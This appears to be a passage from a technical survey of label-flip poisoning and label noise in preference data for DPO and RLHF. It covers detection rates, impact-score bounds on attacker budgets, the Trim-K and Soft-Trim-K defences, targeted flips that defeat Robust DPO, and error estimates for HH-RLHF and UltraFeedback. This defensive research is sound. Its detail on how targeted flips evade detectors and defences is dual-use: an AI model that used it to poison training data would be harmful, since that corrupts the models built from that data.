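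| Margin | z-score | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The detectors based on rewards caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs at a 5% swamping rate. The margin, which most methods in earlier sections rely on, caught 4.5%, slightly fewer than flagging pairs at random would. The detectors missed most of the poisoned pairs because those pairs had fairly normal scores. Masking can't explain the misses, because the reward model had trained only on clean pairs.

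Isolation Forest did worse than chance, so it tended to rate the poisoned pairs as more ordinary than the clean ones. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to about 0.6, but a defender couldn't know in advance to reverse them.

Even the best detector would help little. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, a detection rate of 23.8% and a swamping rate of 5% give a precision of about 9%. Deleting every flagged pair would lower the poisoned share from 2% to 1.6%. In a separate test on the strawberry goal, in which the attacker also controlled the labels, the shift in the reward model's scores had already peaked at 1.5% poisoned. The detector's AUC of 0.808 may also be too high, because the poisoned images came from a different generator than the clean ones, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may have picked up on that difference.

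### What a single flip can do

A defender who can't find the poisoned labels may still be able to limit the harm they do, but this requires knowing how much harm each label could cause. Yang and colleagues show that this harm is simple to describe for a log-linear model, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt.

Take a pair with feature difference $z_i$ and margin $g_i$. Its contribution to the gradient of the DPO loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-g_i)\,z_i$. Flipping the label changes the sign of both $z_i$ and $g_i$, so the contribution becomes $\beta\,\sigma(g_i)\,z_i$. Since $\sigma(g_i)+\sigma(-g_i)=1$, the difference between the two is

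$$\beta\,\sigma(g_i)\,z_i+\beta\,\sigma(-g_i)\,z_i=\beta z_i$$

The margin has dropped out, so a flip changes the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training.

The potential harm of a flip, or impact score, is therefore $s_i=\beta\lVert z_i\rVert$. It is the same for $z_i$ and $-z_i$, so a defender can calculate it before training without trusting the label. Like leverage, it depends only on the features and can't show whether a label is wrong.

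The same result limits the attacker. If no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, a single flip can shift the total gradient by at most $2\beta$. Yang and colleagues deduce that reaching a target model exactly takes at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the target. Suppose the clean data contain 10,000 pairs and their average gradient at the target has length $0.1\beta$. The attacker then needs at least 500 flips, or 5% of the labels. Doubling the dataset with the same average gradient would double the minimum number of flips but leave the percentage unchanged.

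### Trim-K and its guarantee

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), by the same three researchers, turns the impact score into a defence. Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the remaining $N-K$ with ordinary DPO, without trying to decide which labels are flipped. $K$ must be at least as large as the attacker's budget.

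Write $\delta$ for the highest score among the pairs that remain, and $S$ for the sum of the $K$ scores removed. For any choice of up to $K$ flips, the gradient that Trim-K follows differs from the gradient on the full clean dataset by at most

$$B+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}, \qquad B\le\frac{K\delta+S}{N}$$

The second term of the sum covers flips that remain after trimming, each with an impact of at most $\delta$. The term $B$ accounts for the harm done by deleting pairs, since most of the deleted labels may be correct.

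Suppose there are 10,000 pairs with $\beta=1$, and the attacker can flip 1,000. The 1,000 highest scores are all 2, and the rest are 0.5. Without a defence, the worst attack shifts the average gradient by at most $S/N=0.2$. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift it by at most 0.056. But the formula for $B$ adds another 0.25 to the bound, for a total of 0.31, which is a worse guarantee than the 0.2 without a defence.

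This happens with every dataset, because the full formula for Trim-K contains $S/N$ plus two other nonnegative terms. Trim-K can improve on ordinary DPO only if the true value of $B$ is well below its limit, which means the deleted pairs would have taught the model roughly the same things as the others. The defender can't check this without clean labels. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods.

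A second theorem converts the limit on the gradient into a limit on the trained model. If the gradients never differ by more than $\Delta_G$ and the loss has curvature at least $\mu$, the coefficients end up within $\Delta_G/\mu$ of those from clean training, however long training lasts. The theorem assumes that training stays within a fixed distance $R$ of its starting point. The curvature may be very small, which makes the limit loose. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$ for moving away from the reference model raises the curvature to $\mu+\lambda$, but can also increase the difference in gradients by as much as $\lambda R$.

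Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair and lowers the weights of the $K$ most dangerous ones. The pair with rank $r$ gets the weight

$$w=e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau} \quad\text{for } r\le K$$

and all other pairs keep a weight of 1. A small $\tau$ makes the method behave like Trim-K, and a large one makes it behave like ordinary DPO. In the main experiment, with $K=48{,}000$ and $\tau=20{,}000$, the most dangerous pair keeps 9% of its weight, and the top 48,000 pairs keep 38% on average.

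### Three ways to flip 48,000 labels

The researchers tested these methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset based on Reddit. They used fixed features from a small text encoder and flipped 30% of the labels in three ways. Random flips could fall on any pair, while high-impact flips fell on the pairs with the highest scores. Targeted flips aimed for a model that had moved away from the reference model in the opposite direction from the clean model.

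The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model and one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. The divergence measures how far the attack moved the model, not how good its answers are. $K$ is set to zero when no labels are flipped. Robust DPO was given the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips | Random | High-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
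| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K worked very well against the high-impact flips because the pairs it deletes are the ones the attacker flipped. Against the targeted flips, it did worse than no defence. Only 42% of those flips were among the high-impact pairs, so most of the labels that Trim-K deleted were correct. The share of wrong labels fell only from 30% to 25%, and many of the deleted correct labels had a strong influence.

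Against the targeted attack, the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it to 0.118. Two methods designed for shifts between populations did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107. But both were almost as far from the clean model when there was no attack, so they may have just limited how much the model learned.

A defence designed for one kind of label error can fail badly against another. Robust DPO was the best method against random flips, which it is designed to correct, but the worst against targeted flips. Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels that the model contradicts. Once the attack has set the direction of training, the model contradicts correct labels, so reducing their weight helps the attacker.

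Some of these results may depend on the features. Of the 160,000 pairs, 35,256 had an impact score of zero, meaning the two answers had identical features. The encoder processed only the first 256 tokens of the prompt and answer together, so long prompts probably left no room for the answers. No method could learn from those pairs, and flipping their labels would do no harm.

### Smaller attacks on three datasets

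The researchers repeated the targeted attack on samples of 6,000 training pairs from SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The divergences below compare probabilities for only two answers per prompt, so they are not on the same scale as those in the previous table.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty | Soft-Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
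| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

Trim-K without the penalty never beat ordinary DPO, even at 10 and 20% flips. With the penalty, trimming changed the result by at most 0.004. At 5% flips, the penalty moved the model further from the clean one than the attack did. The penalty was clearly worthwhile on all three datasets only at 20% flips. Flipping a fifth of a dataset is a severe attack, and the researchers describe their 30% setting as a stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks.

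### The cost of guarding against nothing

A defender doesn't know how many labels an attacker can flip, and setting $K$ high to be safe does some damage. When the researchers set $K$ to 48,000 on the full SHP data with no flips, Trim-K had a divergence of 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K had 0.007. Both are smaller than the 0.041 that flipping 30% of the labels at random caused under ordinary DPO. The penalty's divergence on clean data was larger than that, at 0.069.

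Deleting pairs by impact score also works less well than deleting them at random if no attacker is targeting high-impact pairs. In another test, the researchers compared Trim-K with deleting equally many pairs at random, using the penalty in both cases. Deleting by impact was better by 0.028 against high-impact flips and 0.009 against targeted flips, but random deletion was better by 0.009 on clean data and 0.004 against random flips. High-impact pairs have very different answers, so they tend to be informative when their labels are right.

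Choosing $K$ well would require information that a defender lacks. With 20% of the labels flipped, the researchers selected $K$ by comparing each trained model with the clean one on held-out pairs. For Trim-K without the penalty, the selected value was zero in eight of nine runs, which amounts to not using the method. With the penalty, the selected value was usually 32%, the largest they tried.

The guarantee applies only when the features are fixed. When a neural network learns its own features, the effect of a flip depends on the network's current state, so a pair that looks harmless at the start of training can become dangerous later. The researchers tried Trim-K on a tiny network with eight hidden units and 30% targeted flips. The divergence was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K alone, 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating the scores every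 500 steps lowered the divergence for the combination to 0.106. They did not test the method on full language-model training, where every update can change the features and each recalculation would require a gradient for every pair.

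## How much of a preference dataset is wrong

The experiments on attacks and defences started with a known number of flipped labels. In real data nobody knows this number, although some of the defences depend on it. Researchers have tried to estimate it for HH-RLHF, which *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) calls the most popular large open dataset of helpful and harmless preferences. Their figures look contradictory mainly because they measure different things.

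### Four figures for one dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the labels. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and saw two answers at each turn. Some workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them by the quality of their writing, without checking their labels. It also dropped every comparison in which the worker chose the weakest available preference, so the pairs that workers found hardest to separate should already be gone.

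| Figure | What the researchers compared | Data |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% contaminated | Labels with a model trained on them | Comparisons |
| 38.97% flagged | Labels with Cleanlab's predictions | 321,600 single answers |
| About 63% agreement | Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers | About 320 test comparisons |
| 56.1% agreement | 50 new participants with the original labels | 20 short comparisons per person |

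The 25% is the Hölder-DPO estimate that Fujisawa and colleagues obtained with Phi-2, and it counts honest disagreement as contamination.

The 38.97% estimate comes from Pan and colleagues, who used Cleanlab before applying their own optimal-transport method. Their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 training comparisons, so they seem to have treated each answer as a separate example. Predicting whether an annotator chose an answer is much harder without seeing the alternative. Suppose every label is right, and the two answers to each prompt are independent draws from the same distribution of quality. Good answers are sometimes rejected for better ones, so even a classifier given the exact quality of every answer would mispredict a quarter of the labels. Confident learning, the method Cleanlab implements, would estimate that about 17% of the labels are wrong, even though none are.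 This estimate approaches 50% as single answers become less useful for predicting the label.

This may explain why Pan and colleagues' estimates are so high for HH-RLHF and for SHP (47.77%), which consist of comparisons. Their estimates were between 1.4% and 6.1% for three datasets that rate each answer separately.

The other two figures compare human labels with other human labels. Bai and colleagues suspect that their 320 examples were harder than average, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The 56.1% comes from Wu, whose participants read other people's conversations. The original crowdworkers wrote the questions themselves, so they may have known better which answer they needed.

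### From disagreement to an error rate

An agreement rate doesn't determine an error rate. The table shows the share of wrong labels that each rate would imply under three assumptions.

| Assumption | 63% agreement | 56.1% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The second group is always right | 37% | 43.9% |
| Both groups err equally often and independently | 24.5% | 32.5% |
| Nobody errs, but honest choices vary | 0% | 0% |

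The last row is possible under Bradley–Terry if every pair has a true margin of about 1.1 (for 63%) or 0.7 (for 56.1%). With a margin of 1.1 and no wrong labels, Hölder-DPO would still estimate a contamination rate of 15 to 25%, depending on how extreme the model's probabilities are. Its estimate for HH-RLHF is therefore compatible with anything from heavy contamination to almost none.

Wu derives an error rate of 10 to 15% from the 63% agreement. If the two groups' errors were independent, that rate would mean Anthropic's researchers were wrong about a third of the time. The range may still be about right, because Min and colleagues' human checkers judged 13 of 100 random helpfulness labels from HH-RLHF to be wrong. Allowing for the small sample, this suggests that roughly 8 to 21% of the dataset's helpfulness labels are wrong. This check is the most direct evidence of how accurate the four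 estimates are, and it makes 39% look much too high, at least for the helpfulness comparisons.

### Two hundred swapped choices

One way to look for mistakes is to ask annotators to confirm their own choices. Wu tested whether people would notice if someone changed their answer. Each of the 50 participants judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF and, for half of them, explained the choice on a second page, which showed only one answer under a heading that called it the participant's selection. On four of the 20 trials, it was the answer they had rejected.

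Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The second page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

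The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are unreliable. Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, so the experiment measured how often they noticed an error, not how often they made one. Many also seem to have remembered their real preference:

| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
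| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Only vague praise or criticism | 35.5% |

Someone who compared the explanations with both answers could in principle have spotted 87 of the swaps, nearly five times as many as the participants reported. Asking people to write down their reasons may therefore be more useful for finding recording errors than asking them to confirm their choices. However, the interface made swaps unusually hard to notice because it hid the other answer, while many annotation tools keep both visible.

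### Disagreement for a reason

A label can also differ from other people's because the annotator has different preferences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. After reading samples of these pairs, they listed the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common were:

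| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, such as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

For example, one person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and a reasonable reader could prefer either. The percentages are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, but carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement among annotators.

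The task itself can create disagreement. When *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When they gave a single overall judgement instead, agreement fell to 61.7%, and the approval rate in quality inspections fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Some of the apparent errors came from asking people to weigh two criteria without telling them how.

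Agreement with an AI's labels also depends on whom the developer asks. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts agreed with an AI's labels on 64% of 209 comparisons, while annotators hired from the general public agreed on 44%. Jha found the opposite pattern on MultiPref, where language models agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts. A developer therefore can't assume in advance which group an AI judge will agree with more.

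### When a filter removes the minority

Suppose 100 annotators compare short and detailed answers that are equally accurate. Seventy always prefer the short one and thirty always prefer the detailed one. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives the short answers a margin of 0.85, which correctly predicts that 70% of people will choose them. Hölder-DPO with $\gamma=2$ pushes this probability towards 1, estimates a contamination rate of 30%, and flags every label from the minority. None of the flagged labels is wrong, so its precision is zero. Retraining on the remaining labels would make the preference for short answers look unanimous.

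The helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF follow conflicting criteria. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness labels, and vice versa. A screen trained only on helpfulness would flag most of the harmlessness labels, even though they are correct for their own task. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, since a model can learn which criterion suits which prompt. A model can't adjust to personal taste in the same way if the prompt contains no information about the reader.

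The best argument for removing contested pairs is that a single score can't represent the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every annotation instead of the majority vote didn't solve this. A language model trained on such scores learns to strongly favour one group's preferred answer, even if that group won by a single vote. Leaving these pairs out lets the developer choose a policy openly, such as asking the user how much detail they want. The public release of HelpSteer2 excludes samples with high disagreement.

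Removing divisive pairs doesn't make the model neutral, which is the best argument for keeping them. The model still has to choose a length for its answers, and it will follow whatever the remaining pairs reward. The disagreement is also useful information. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, and these models recognised divisive pairs with an AUC 0.16 higher than standard models.

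Both arguments are about removing a contested pair along with all its labels. Most filters in preference learning are harder to defend, because they work with one label per pair and delete only the labels that contradict the majority. A developer who wants to exclude contested questions should remove the labels on both sides, which requires knowing which questions are contested.

### A top score for a bad answer

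A systematic error can escape notice even without human annotators, as happened with UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. It gave each answer a written critique with an overall score, and separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The developers of Zephyr, an open chatbot, used the overall scores to choose the preferred answers.

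Argilla, a company that makes data annotation software, found the problem while preparing to train its own model, Notus. Its staff sorted the data to show the highest-rated preferred answers first and saw that some of them were poor. When they added GPT-4's critiques, they saw very negative comments beside scores of 10, the highest possible. They soon found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug, and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

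While the scores were being repaired, Argilla replaced them with the average of the four separate ratings, which changed the preferred answer in about half of the cases. Wu attributes the change to the scoring bug, but the bug affected only 2,000 examples, about 3% of the prompts. Most of the difference must have come from using another measure of quality. Although the original scores and the averages came from the same judge rating the same answers, they agreed on the best answer only about twice as often as the 25% expected from picking at random among four answers.

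No outlier test could identify which half is wrong, because when two sets of labels differ this often, a model trained on either one will treat many labels in the other as mistakes. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing UltraFeedback's ratings to one preferred answer also forces a choice between helpfulness and safety when the more helpful answer is less safe.

The bug was rarer, but still hard to detect statistically. A score of 10 is normal for an excellent answer, so the wrong scores didn't stand out from the right ones. The errors also all promoted bad answers. If a bug like this affects every answer of a certain type, a model can learn the error as a rule, just as it can learn a consistent bias towards long answers. Argilla found the bug because each row contained a second piece of evidence, the critique, which the bug had not changed.

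Benchmarks would not have revealed the problem either. Notus, trained with Zephyr's recipe on the new preferences, scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 90.6% and 7.34.

### Second opinions, random audits and annotator identities

Repeated annotations can correct random errors. In the margin-of-3 dataset with 20% flips, one label favours the better answer 77% of the time. If each new label is independent, a majority of three does so 87% of the time, and a majority of five 92%. But when most annotators share a bias, voting increases the error rate. If 60% of annotators choose a longer but less accurate answer, a single label is right 40% of the time and a majority of five only 32%.

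Repeated labels are also the simplest way to find contested pairs. When people are split 70 to 30, two annotations reveal the disagreement 42% of the time and four reveal it 75% of the time. Asking the same person again after a delay instead tests whether their preference is stable, since people usually repeat a genuine preference but are unlikely to repeat a careless click.

Annotator identities help distinguish carelessness from differences in taste. In the example with 100 annotators, suppose each person labels 20 pairs. If the 30% of labels favouring detailed answers were random slips, each person would choose the detailed answer about six times. If they reflected a real difference in taste, 30 people would choose it all 20 times and the others never would. Without annotator names, the two datasets would look identical. Identities don't show whose taste is right, though, so RE-PO could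 still give the consistent minority low reliability scores.

Annotator IDs would be particularly useful for HH-RLHF. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. If that share held for the whole training set, one person's habits would affect about 6,400 comparisons. The public data contain only the chosen and rejected conversations, so nobody outside Anthropic can check each worker's share.

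Auditing a random sample of labels estimates the error rate, which the other methods have to assume. The sample must be random because checking only the labels a filter flagged measures the filter's precision but not how many wrong labels it missed. On ImageNet, most of the wrong labels were among the images that confident learning had not flagged. If about 13% of labels are wrong, checking 1,100 random ones would estimate the rate to within about two percentage points, even for a dataset with millions of comparisons. Masking can't affect this estimate because selecting the sample doesn't depend on a fitted model.

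The auditors' standards can affect the audit's result, so auditors should judge the answers without seeing the original label and be able to call a pair a tie or a matter of taste. At least two people should judge each pair. Otherwise, every difference of opinion with a single auditor would count as an error, as it does in the agreement table's 37%.
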